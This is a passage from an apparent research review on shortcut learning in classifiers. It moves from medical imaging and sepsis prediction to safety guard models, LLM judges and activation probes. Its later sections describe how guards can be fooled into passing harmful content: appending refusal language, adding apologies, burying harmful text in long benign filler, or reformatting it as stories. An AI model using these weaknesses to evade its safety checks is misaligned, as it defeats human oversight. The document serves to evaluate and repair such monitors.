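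All these comparisons share the weakness that patients with drains and patients without them are different people. A large pneumothorax is more likely to get a drain and may also be easier to see. A network that didn't use drains as a cue could therefore still show some of the gap.

Not every network has this gap. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested a commercial network for reading chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which pressure builds up in the chest. They found no clinically significant drop, defined as an AUC difference of more than 0.05, in any subgroup they checked, including patients with and without a drain. They credit the network's comprehensive training, but a test of one finished product can't isolate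 the reason.

### Ink around a mole

Surgeons often mark the skin around a mole before removing it, and they are more likely to remove a mole that looks like melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Photographs of melanomas may therefore contain more ink than photographs of harmless moles. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether these markings affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images.

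They photographed the same 130 moles with and without violet surgical ink on the surrounding skin. They also cropped the images to leave the ink out. Of the 130 moles, 23 were melanomas and 107 were benign. The sensitivities and specificities they report work out to these counts:

| Photograph | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
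| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

This is better evidence than the comparison of patients with and without drains because each mole serves as its own control. Marking the skin next to a benign mole with ink doesn't make the mole more dangerous, but it more than tripled the false alarms.

The AUC fell by less than five points, a drop unlikely to alarm anyone. The ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so much of the ranking stayed the same. But a fixed threshold that had worked on unmarked skin now flagged more than half of the benign moles.

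Cropping gave better results than photographing clean skin. Leaving out the ink can't explain the difference, so cropping must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by removing other distractions around the mole. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the shortcut may have arisen because ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images.

### Sepsis scores before and after doctors act

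A patient's electronic record can also reflect a doctor's suspicions. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. The company Epic Systems sells hospitals a sepsis model that reads the record every 20 minutes and scores the patient's risk from 0 to 100. (A later section covers its performance in hospitals.) Its inputs include antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection.

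In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 (4.9%) of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay and calculated the results three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They used orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that doctors had begun to act.

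| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that point and before doctors began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 5% in the last row is about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so before doctors had acted, a hospital could have found sepsis about as often by picking patients at random.

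The middle row may not be a fair test of prediction, even though it excludes everything after the formal onset of sepsis, because doctors had already ordered a relevant test or treatment by then in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey that also suggests the formal definition lags behind doctors' judgement. The 153 clinicians surveyed read accounts of real cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis.

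Patient records contain less information earlier in a stay, so the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 should not all be attributed to copying doctors. The median sepsis patient had 79 orders on file when they met the definition, but only 22 when doctors first acted. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By a rough estimate, having less information could account for nine of the 15 points that Epic's model lost. The other six are consistent with the model relying on what doctors were doing.

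Excluding scores after the first order for blood cultures cut the AUC to 0.53, while excluding those after the first order for fluids left it at 0.61. Doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so the lower AUC for cultures is roughly what one would expect if the model relies partly on signs of their suspicion.

Clinical researchers call this problem label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the answer. Testers can correct for it by scoring the model only on the period when its warning could still change what happens.

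### How refusals came to predict the "unharmful" label

A developer who wants to train an output guard needs both safe and harmful responses to dangerous prompts. The easy way to get safe ones is to send the prompts to a model with safety training, which mostly refuses. Harmful ones are easier to get from a model without that training, such as the base models that the Qwen Team used. Each step is reasonable, but together they produce a dataset in which harmful responses almost never contain a refusal, so nearly every response that refuses is safe.

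Feng and colleagues counted the results in two training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

| Response | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies | Unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A rule that labels every refusal "unharmful" and everything else "harmful" would correctly label 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train without assessing any harm. Like Zech and colleagues' hospital-only model, this rule is a baseline, and a guard has to beat its score.

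A refusal, unlike ink next to a mole, is often good evidence, because a response that only refuses is harmless and a guard should pass it. The shortcut causes errors when a response contains both refusal language and harmful material. WildGuardMix has no examples of that combination, so training on its responses doesn't penalise a guard for treating a refusal as decisive. The 114 examples in GR-Train are 0.26% of the total, so a guard could get them all wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

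The sepsis study suggests a stricter way to score output guards. If a model has already refused, an alarm adds little, just as a sepsis warning adds little once the doctor has ordered antibiotics. The guard is needed when the model fails to refuse. A developer could therefore score the guard only on responses that aren't refusals, of which WildGuardMix has 10,635. A guard that only detected refusals would do no better than chance on these responses.

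### Adding refusal language to harmful responses

To test whether guards rely on this imbalance, Feng and colleagues used much the same design as the study of ink on skin. They took responses that people had labeled harmful and added a short refusal, leaving the prompt and the harmful content unchanged. As a control, they added neutral sentences of similar length to the same responses. If a guard changed its verdict after the refusal but not after the neutral text, the refusal must have caused the change.

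They tested nine guards on 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix. For each response they tried three refusals and counted a failure if at least one changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "unharmful". They did the same with three neutral sentences. The table's last column gives the failure rate after a repair, described below, that they tried on seven of the guards.

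| Guard | Training data | Refusal added | Neutral text added | Refusal added, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
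| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% | – |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% | – |

The 37.7% for WildGuard is a share of all the harmful responses, including those it missed at first. It originally caught 67.4%, so the added refusals undid more than half of its correct detections, and the share it caught on every version fell to about 30%. On a second test set, drawn from Aegis2, the figure was 54.8%.

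The neutral controls matter for the guards with lower scores. Nemotron Safety Guard changed its verdict in 5.6% of cases after a refusal, but almost as often after irrelevant text, so most of that 5.6% seems to be general instability rather than a reaction to the refusal. The same goes for much of the failure rate of the larger LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard models.

Feng and colleagues also tested pieces of refusals on WildGuard. One fragment shared several words with a full refusal but didn't refuse anything, and adding it changed no verdicts. The more completely the added text expressed a refusal, the more verdicts it changed. WildGuard was therefore responding to the meaning of a refusal and not just to a few words, which makes the fault harder to fix with a list of banned phrases.

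Smaller guards generally did worse. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller model's failure rate averaged six to seven points higher across all the tests. This is inconvenient for developers, who like small guards because they use little enough compute to run on every response.

In many cases, an added refusal changed a guard's verdict on harm without changing its verdict on whether the response was a refusal, so mistaking the altered responses for refusals does not fully explain the changes. Feng and colleagues compared the two verdicts in the five guards that give both. When an added refusal changed the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict in 65.5% of cases for GuardReasoner-1B, but in only 18.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

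### Varied safe responses as a possible protection

The two Nemotron guards, which stayed close to their control rates, learned from a differently built dataset. Aegis2 added 5,200 synthetic safe responses that went beyond plain refusal by offering a different kind of help, explaining why the request was dangerous or changing the subject. These additions include safe responses with no refusal, so whether a response contains a refusal reveals less about its label, but they don't supply the missing examples that combine refusal with harm.

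The pattern across the nine guards fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The guards also differ in their underlying models, sizes and training methods, and LlamaGuard3-8B came within about two points of its control rate on undisclosed data. Someone would need to train the same guard with and without the varied safe responses and run the test on both versions.

### Switching off part of the guard

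Retraining a guard on better data is expensive, so Feng and colleagues tried to repair existing ones. A language model contains many small components, such as neurons and the attention heads that carry information between tokens. The researchers froze each guard's weights, attached an on-off switch to every head and neuron, and trained only the switches. The training data consisted of 300 pairs, each containing a harmful response and a refusal that had changed the guard's verdict, and 150 ordinary responses, half of them genuine refusals.

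Training pushed the switches towards settings where the components left on reproduced the guard's normal verdicts and the components switched off, if run by themselves, reproduced the mistaken ones. A further penalty kept the number switched off small. The researchers then permanently disabled the switched-off components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard.

The average failure rate across the seven repaired guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Before the repair, neutral text had changed an average of 4.2% of the same guards' verdicts, so the remaining effect is about the size of ordinary instability. The two GuardReasoner models improved least. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the repair, the average failure rate fell from 17.0% to 4.0%.

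A low failure rate can make such a repair look better than it is. When the researchers disabled only neurons in WildGuard, the failure rate dropped to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of harmful responses without any added text. The failure rate counts only correct verdicts that are lost when text is added, so it can fall because the guard gives fewer correct verdicts to begin with. Disabling heads and neurons together avoided this problem, and the average share of harmful responses caught on WildGuardTest rose from 71.6% to 76.7%.

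For some guards, part of that rise came from flagging more responses overall. The published scores imply that LlamaGuard3-1B wrongly flagged about 79 of the 1,406 acceptable responses before the repair and about 168 after it. Qwen3Guard-8B's count hardly changed, from about 69 to 72. A developer would want to see these counts before adopting the method, since doubling the false alarms could do more harm than the shortcut did.

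The repaired guards could still recognise genuine refusals, though their average success rate fell from 98.9% to 96.9% among the five with reported results. So the components behind the shortcut are at least partly separate from those that detect real refusals, and a developer can remove the shortcut without giving up refusal detection.

### Apologies and LLM judges

LLM judges have a related fault that affects comparisons between models. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from five families, all models from 2024 or earlier. The study collected 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts on topics such as self-harm and misinformation, and three people judged each pair.

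Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had AI judges compare a response with a copy that differed only by an added apology, so the correct answer was a tie. They measured how much more often the copy with the apology won than lost, on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83 and Claude 3 Haiku 67. Command R Plus was almost unaffected at −2, while the smaller Command R scored −49, meaning the copy with the apology lost more often than it won.

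These numbers probably exaggerate the practical problem. When two responses are identical except for an apology, a judge that tends to avoid ties can only choose between them based on the apology. The second test was closer to real use. The judges compared responses from two different models, first as written and then with an apology added to every response from one of the models. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by at least ten points with four other judges, but fell by eight points with Command R.

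A shift that large can exceed the difference between the models being compared. A developer could make a model look safer by training it to apologise more, without reducing the harm in its answers. The result would also depend on the judge, since one like Command R would penalise the extra apologies.

In the second test, the order of the two responses caused more error than apologies did. Swapping the order moved win rates by up to 29 points. A tester can cancel much of that effect by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did in their apology tests. An apology written by one of the models is harder to cancel because it is part of the response.

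Measuring how often an LLM judge agrees with people, the usual check, can miss that the judge is relying on signs of refusal rather than on safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe responses contain an apology. A judge that recognised apologies would agree with people much of the time, as would one that recognised safety. In their own results, larger models generally agreed with people more often than smaller ones but were not consistently less sensitive to added text.

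They also tried panels of judges that decided by majority vote. The best panel had three members, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. It was much steadier than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected it. A panel can cancel a bias only when some members have the opposite bias, and ten of the 11 judges either favoured apologies in the second test or were barely affected by them.

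The cause is less clear for judges than for guards. Feng and colleagues could count refusals and labels in the data that trained WildGuard, but the companies behind most of these judges don't publish their training data. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that apologies and safety go together in ordinary text because models usually apologise when they refuse an unsafe request. That would explain why some judges favour apologies, but not why Command R disfavoured them.

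## Marks left by scanners, text generators and formats

Some shortcuts come from how an example was recorded or produced, unlike chest drains and refusals, which come from what happened to the patient or in the conversation. An X-ray carries traces of the scanner, a tissue slide has the colours of one laboratory's stain, and a synthetic prompt has the style of the language model that wrote it. These marks become shortcuts when the positive and negative examples come from different equipment or writers.

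### Hip fractures and the scanner

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. A patient with a suspected fracture may go to a different department, on a more urgent order, and so be X-rayed on a different scanner. From the image alone, the researchers' models identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, the manufacturer with 0.98 and a high-priority order with 0.79. They detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

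Another model predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 using only facts about the hospital's process, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order. Adding the X-ray to those facts gave no measurable improvement.

Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set but not the image model to find out how much of the 0.78 came from detecting fractures. They paired each of the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture with the fracture-free X-ray most similar to it on the recorded variables. The more variables they matched, the less the model could gain by recognising the type of patient or the scanner. The counts in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, which Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) released under the same title.

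| X-rays without fractures matched on | AUC | Fractures flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chosen at random) | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| Age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| All of these and the hospital's process | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

The number of fractures flagged hardly changes because the fracture X-rays are the same in every row, and it varies slightly only because the researchers reset the threshold each time. The false alarm rate rises from 23% to 63%. The model was flagging the kind of X-ray that fracture patients tend to have, whether or not it showed a fracture. On the strictest test, it did no better than chance (95% confidence interval for AUC, 0.46 to 0.58). If the researchers had matched only on age and sex, they would have missed the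 problem almost entirely.

The classifier's design probably made the problem worse. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which can erase a thin fracture line, and summarised it in the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten. The training set also had only 572 fractures. The study shows how a classifier can reach 0.78 with almost no ability to detect fractures, but not that such classifiers are typical.

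Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a network that another team had trained on emergency patients in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched X-rays. That network cropped each image to the hip joint, kept much more detail, and was trained on about twice as many X-rays, 12% of them with fractures. The Australian data recorded fewer variables, so the matching was looser, but a network that relied mainly on those variables should still have lost some accuracy.

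A classifier that uses patient information without anyone knowing can also mislead a doctor who already has that information. The doctor may raise an estimate because the patient is old and has fallen, then raise it again because of a score that partly reflects the same facts. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together, so the loss in performance was small in this case.

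### Two machines of the same model

Buying identical machines may not solve the problem, because two devices of the same model can leave different marks on their images. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging is a newer technique that fires laser pulses into tissue and records the returning ultrasound to map blood and its oxygen. The study used images from two devices of the same model, covering 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. One device had broken sensors that left streaks and a ring-shaped noise pattern, while some sensors on the other responded slightly too early.

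The researchers corrected these faults in five steps, which made the images look much more alike. A source classifier still distinguished the two devices with an AUC of 1.0. Its AUC was 0.98 when it was given all six wavelengths of light from a patch three millimetres square, about 1% of the image.

They then varied how strongly the device predicted illness in the training data, much as Zech and colleagues had varied the pneumonia rate at two hospitals. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, φ. If half the people are ill and each device scanned half of them, it reduces to

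φ = P(ill | device 1) − P(ill | device 2).

A φ of 0.25 then means that 62.5% of the people scanned on one device were ill, compared with 37.5% on the other. Small studies could easily have a gap that size by accident, and it was already enough to bias the disease classifier towards predicting illness on one device and health on the other. When φ reached 1 or −1, the predictions depended on the device alone.

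When φ was zero in the training data, the classifier did about equally well on both devices, although its early layers still held information about which device had made the image. This supports the earlier point that a recognisable source does little harm if it doesn't predict the label. Balancing the data worked better than cleaning up the images, but it meant discarding data from a small collection.

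The size of the effect may not carry over to other diseases. Here the device was very easy to recognise and the disease was hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77, so the classifier had only weak signs of disease to use instead of the shortcut. The two devices were also different versions of the same model, and only one had European certification, which may explain some of the differences.

### How language models mark their text

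Text generators also leave identifying marks in their output. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave several language models the same prompts and trained a classifier to tell which model had written each response. The classifier was highly accurate, and shuffling the words in the responses lowered its accuracy only slightly. Since shuffling destroys word order, much of the identifying information must be in which words a model chooses.

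This matters for guard models because much of their training data is now synthetic. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes typical synthetic prompts as too clean, with uniform grammar and unusually explicit requests, and warns that a guard may learn these traits instead of the safety policy. To prevent this, its developers retrieve a realistic piece of text and have the generator copy its length, tone and vocabulary, for harmful and harmless prompts alike. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard whose developers used 74 language models as generators. Each model wrote pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless, with similar wording.

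Both methods leave the style recognisable but try to stop it from predicting the label, as Bender and colleagues did by balancing their two devices. Pairing is easier with text than with patients, because a developer can use the same generator to write the missing half of a pair, while a hospital has no healthy version of the same patient to compare.

Format can also sway an LLM judge. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses as lists, news reports or stories. The rewriting wasn't meant to hide anything, and it had almost no effect on human verdicts. But the story format made some LLM judges more likely to pass unsafe responses, while lists slightly improved every LLM judge's accuracy. The results don't show why format affects the judges, and without their training data nobody can check whether the stories in it were usually labelled safe.

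### Questions labelled safe and commands labelled harmful

The training data for the guard model WildGuard are public, so Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) could check them directly for such a pattern. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* reports that the safe prompts tended to be questions, such as how to beat the competition, and the harmful ones commands, such as an instruction to write a blog post shaming a teenager. A guard trained on these data could lower its training loss by treating a question mark as a sign of safety.

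To find the words most closely tied to each label, they used local mutual information. For a word w and a label y,

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ).

The logarithm is zero when the label is equally common with and without the word, positive when it is more common with the word, and negative when it is less common. Multiplying by p(w, y), which is how often the word and label occur together, gives more weight to common words. Suppose half of all prompts are safe, "how" appears in 10% of prompts, and 90% of those are safe. Its LMI for the safe label is 0.09 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.053. A rare word that appears in 0.1% of prompts, all of them safe, gets only 0.001 × log(1/0.5), or about 0.0007. The rare word is a more reliable sign that a prompt is safe, but it appears so seldom that using it barely affects a classifier's training loss.

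The five highest-scoring items for the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Tasawong and colleagues took the top 100 words for each label and measured how much of each prompt those words made up. They then tested WildGuard on six benchmarks. The word columns below describe only the safe prompts.

| Data | Safe-label words | Harmful-label words | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
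|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training set | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 99.0% | 68.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 99.2% | 39.9% |

Tasawong and colleagues point out that WildGuard's alarms were most reliable on XSTest, where the safe prompts have nearly the same mix of words as in training. The rest of the table fits their explanation less well. Safe prompts in WildGuardTest and OR-Bench have similar shares of both kinds of word, yet 92.6% of the alarms were correct on one and 39.9% on the other. Positive predictive value also depends on how many prompts in a benchmark are harmful, and the researchers used only the hard safe prompts from OR-Bench. (A later section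 covers harmless prompts with alarming words.)

Results on XSTest also suggest that WildGuard does more than count keywords. In the benchmark's harmful prompts, words tied to the safe label make up 36.2% of the text, and words tied to the harmful label make up 13.5%. A guard that only counted words would pass most of these prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

Experiments that changed the words gave more direct evidence that words influence the verdict. When the researchers gave the guards WildGuard and NemoGuard meaningless strings of words, both generally flagged more of the strings as the number of harmful-label words increased. Adding safe-label words to harmful prompts made both guards miss more of them, and NemoGuard was affected much more. However, a meaningless string of alarming words is an unusual input, and a guard's reaction to it may be weak evidence of how it treats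 ordinary sentences.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried subtracting the influence of keywords from WildGuard's score f(X) for a prompt X. They shuffled the words, which destroys the sentence but keeps the vocabulary, scored the shuffled version, and took away part of the result:

adjusted score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X).

Here λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The table shows the averages over the six benchmarks at full strength.

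| Correction | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| For harmful-label words | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| For safe-label words | 95.0% | 65.1% |

Correcting for harmful-label words removes false alarms but also loses real detections, because some of those words are fair evidence of harm and the subtraction discounts them along with the rest. Correcting for safe-label words has the opposite effect. Raising or lowering the alarm threshold produces the same kind of trade-off, so the trade-off alone is weak evidence that the guard has become better at judging harm. F1, a score that reflects both false alarms and missed detections, rose from 79.6 to 80.8 at best. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the problem is better fixed in training.

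### A self-harm detector trained on two forums

*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector whose training data had both a source problem and a style problem. The positive examples came from a Reddit forum called SuicideWatch and the negatives from a forum for teenagers, so the forum alone determined each post's label. All of the text was written by people and none by language models. The detector was 97% accurate on held-out posts from the same two forums.

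Zhang and Ren tested this detector on company data and on paraphrased forum posts. They then trained two new detectors and tested them on the company data and public benchmarks.

The company data included 20,000 texts from logs of people using language models. The published rates imply that 89 of these texts concerned self-harm, and that the detector caught 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms. The false alarms came from only 0.4% of the harmless texts, but they outnumbered the correct alarms because self-harm was so rare in the logs. The logs differ from the forums in topic as well as authorship, and they include prompts that users typed, so this test can't show whether machine writing caused the detector's errors.

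Zhang and Ren had a small language model paraphrase the forum posts and ran the detector again. Its sensitivity fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while its false positive rate rose only from 1.8% to 1.9%. They argue that the paraphrases kept the meaning, since more than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of similarity. But that measure can miss lost content. In one pair that they print, the paraphrase leaves out the passage about feeling alone and still scores 0.91, and the detector classifies the original as self-harm and the paraphrase as harmless. Some of the drop in sensitivity may therefore be due to lost content.

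Zhang and Ren trained two new detectors using harmless log texts that the first detector had wrongly flagged. For one, they added these texts as a third category alongside the posts from the two forums. For the other, they dropped the teenagers' posts and trained the detector to separate SuicideWatch posts from the harmless log texts. The counts are again calculated from the published rates.

| Training data | Self-harm texts caught in the logs | False alarms |
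|---|---|---|
| Two forums | 32 of 89 | 74 |
| Two forums and harmless log texts | 83 of 89 | 18 |
| SuicideWatch and harmless log texts | 85 of 89 | 28 |

Both remedies worked well on the logs. The improvement in sensitivity is surprising because neither remedy added examples of self-harm. In the last row, every harmful training example came from a forum and every harmless one from the logs. A detector that had only learned to recognise log text would have labelled everything in the logs harmless, including the self-harm, but this one caught nearly all of the self-harm. Perhaps training on the new harmless texts, which the first detector had wrongly flagged, made the second rely more on the subject of the text.

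However, the added training texts came from the same logs as the test, so this is close to an internal test. On two public benchmarks from other sources, both retrained detectors had poor sensitivity and positive predictive value. Zhang and Ren attribute that to the benchmarks' few cases of self-harm and some wrong labels. They may be right, but the remedy still lacks a good external test.

### Slides stained in other hospitals

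A classifier can also do badly on unfamiliar data without having learned a shortcut. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make cells visible under a microscope, and the colours vary between laboratories. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained seven classifiers to distinguish 14 types of soft tissue tumour, many of them sarcomas. Six of the seven used foundation models, large networks already trained on huge collections of slides, and the other was ResNet50, an older kind of network. The main training slides all came from one London hospital's laboratory and one type of scanner.

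The researchers then tested the classifiers on 813 slides, most of them stained at other hospitals. The middle columns give accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses. The last column gives the results after the researchers added 121 slides from the same varied collection to the training set and tested again.

| Model | Slides from the training laboratory | Slides mostly from elsewhere | Significant gain from 121 extra slides |
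|---|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | Yes |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | No |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | No |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | Yes |
| CONCH | 91.1% | 73.7% | Yes |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | No |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | Yes |

The best three models lost between 6 and 10 points. A few outside slides recovered much of the loss for some models, but the gain was not statistically significant for TITAN, Virchow and PRISM, which had lost the least of the seven.

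The stain could not have been a shortcut for the diagnosis in the main training set, because every slide came from the same laboratory and its colours were equally common with every diagnosis. The classifiers had not been trained on other colours. This is a change in the data, so the natural remedy is to train on more varied slides, and balancing the labels would do nothing.

The stain may not explain the whole loss. Chai and colleagues had slices from one tumour of each type stained in 30 hospitals and scanned on three machines. The colours varied more by scanner than by laboratory. When they plotted the internal features of UNI-v2 and TITAN, the slides did not group by laboratory. Such plots are crude, but they leave open the possibility that the outside slides also showed harder or less typical cases.

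### Harmful passages in long texts

Length has a similar effect on guard models. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded short, labelled texts with harmless Wikipedia passages and measured how often guards still classified them correctly. They tested 13 guards, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, on texts from 256 to 32,768 words long. Between the shortest and longest texts, sensitivity fell by an average of 50 points, while the share of safe texts that the guards passed fell by about one point. The table shows the sensitivity of four guards.

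| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

WildGuard's last figure partly reflects a different fault, because about 40% of its outputs at that length were not usable verdicts and the researchers counted those as wrong.

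The same fall could in principle come from a shortcut, if long training examples were mostly safe and a guard learned to treat length as a sign of safety. Chen and colleagues tested this by filling the space with copies of the harmful text instead of harmless passages. A guard that relied on length should have passed these equally long inputs as safe too. Average sensitivity fell from 85% to 68% with the copies, compared with 76% to 25% with the harmless filler. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, as the harmful part becomes a smaller share of what the guard reads. The smaller fall with copies could come partly from a weak length shortcut, or from limits on how much text a guard can process.

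The sensitivity of six guards still fell by 41 points when the researchers used real chats as filler, by 35 with computer code and by 33 with Chinese text. The guards may have learned to treat encyclopedia prose as safe, but that shortcut alone would not explain these drops.

Measurements inside the same six guards also point to dilution. A language model assigns each earlier token a share of its attention, a weight that determines how much the token affects the next step. At the point where a guard gives its verdict, the harmful passage received between a third and a fifth as much attention in the longest texts as in the shortest. Hiding the filler raised average sensitivity from 48% to 70%. The guards could recognise much of the harmful material but lost it among the rest, as did the averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on long prompts. (A later section returns to probes and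 long inputs.)

Because the guards can still detect the harm, developers can recover much of the loss without retraining. Chen and colleagues cut texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on every piece and flagged the text if the guard flagged any piece. They used the length of the text to decide whether to cut it and how large to make the pieces. On their own test, average F1 for the six guards rose from 65 to 82. Guards that already handled long texts well gained little, and PolyGuard gained nothing on average over five benchmarks.

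Cutting up the text costs extra computing and gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability q, and its errors on different pieces are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N pieces is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

A text of 32,768 words makes 128 pieces of 256 words. If the false alarm rate for each piece, q, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole text is 12%, and it rises to 72% if q is 1%. Errors on neighbouring pieces are probably not independent, which would lower these figures, but a threshold that suits short messages may still be too low for a long document cut into pieces.

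## Monitors that read a model's internal activations

Shortcuts in wording or format can mislead an activation probe even though it doesn't read the text of a conversation, because the model's activations also carry traces of wording and format. Some probes also miss short harmful passages in long inputs, as guard models do.

### Building a probe

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. The developer of a monitor first chooses which layer to read. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of Gemini. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt earlier probes and for each one chose the earliest layer that gave the best result on examples held back from training. For two probes, this rule gave layers 4 and 5, which looked too early,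 so the researchers used a separate set of role-played lies to choose later layers.

The developer also decides which tokens to read. Some probes use only the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole input. Others score every token and combine the scores. The developer then runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations and fits a linear classifier to them. If x_j is the list of activations at token j of an input with n tokens, an averaging probe computes

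score = (1/n) Σ_j (w · x_j) + b.

w holds one weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to lower the usual penalty without changing the language model.

The last step is to set a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one with the lowest weighted error on a validation set. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions less heavily than either.

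### Why activations reveal format and source

Almost everything about the text so far helps a language model predict the next token, including its language, layout and topic, and the role the model has been told to play. Traces of all these end up in the activations. Fomin's source classifier, for instance, could usually identify the dataset from the activations alone. Training a probe finds any weighted sum of activations that separates the two labels, so the probe can use traces of the dataset if they predict the label.

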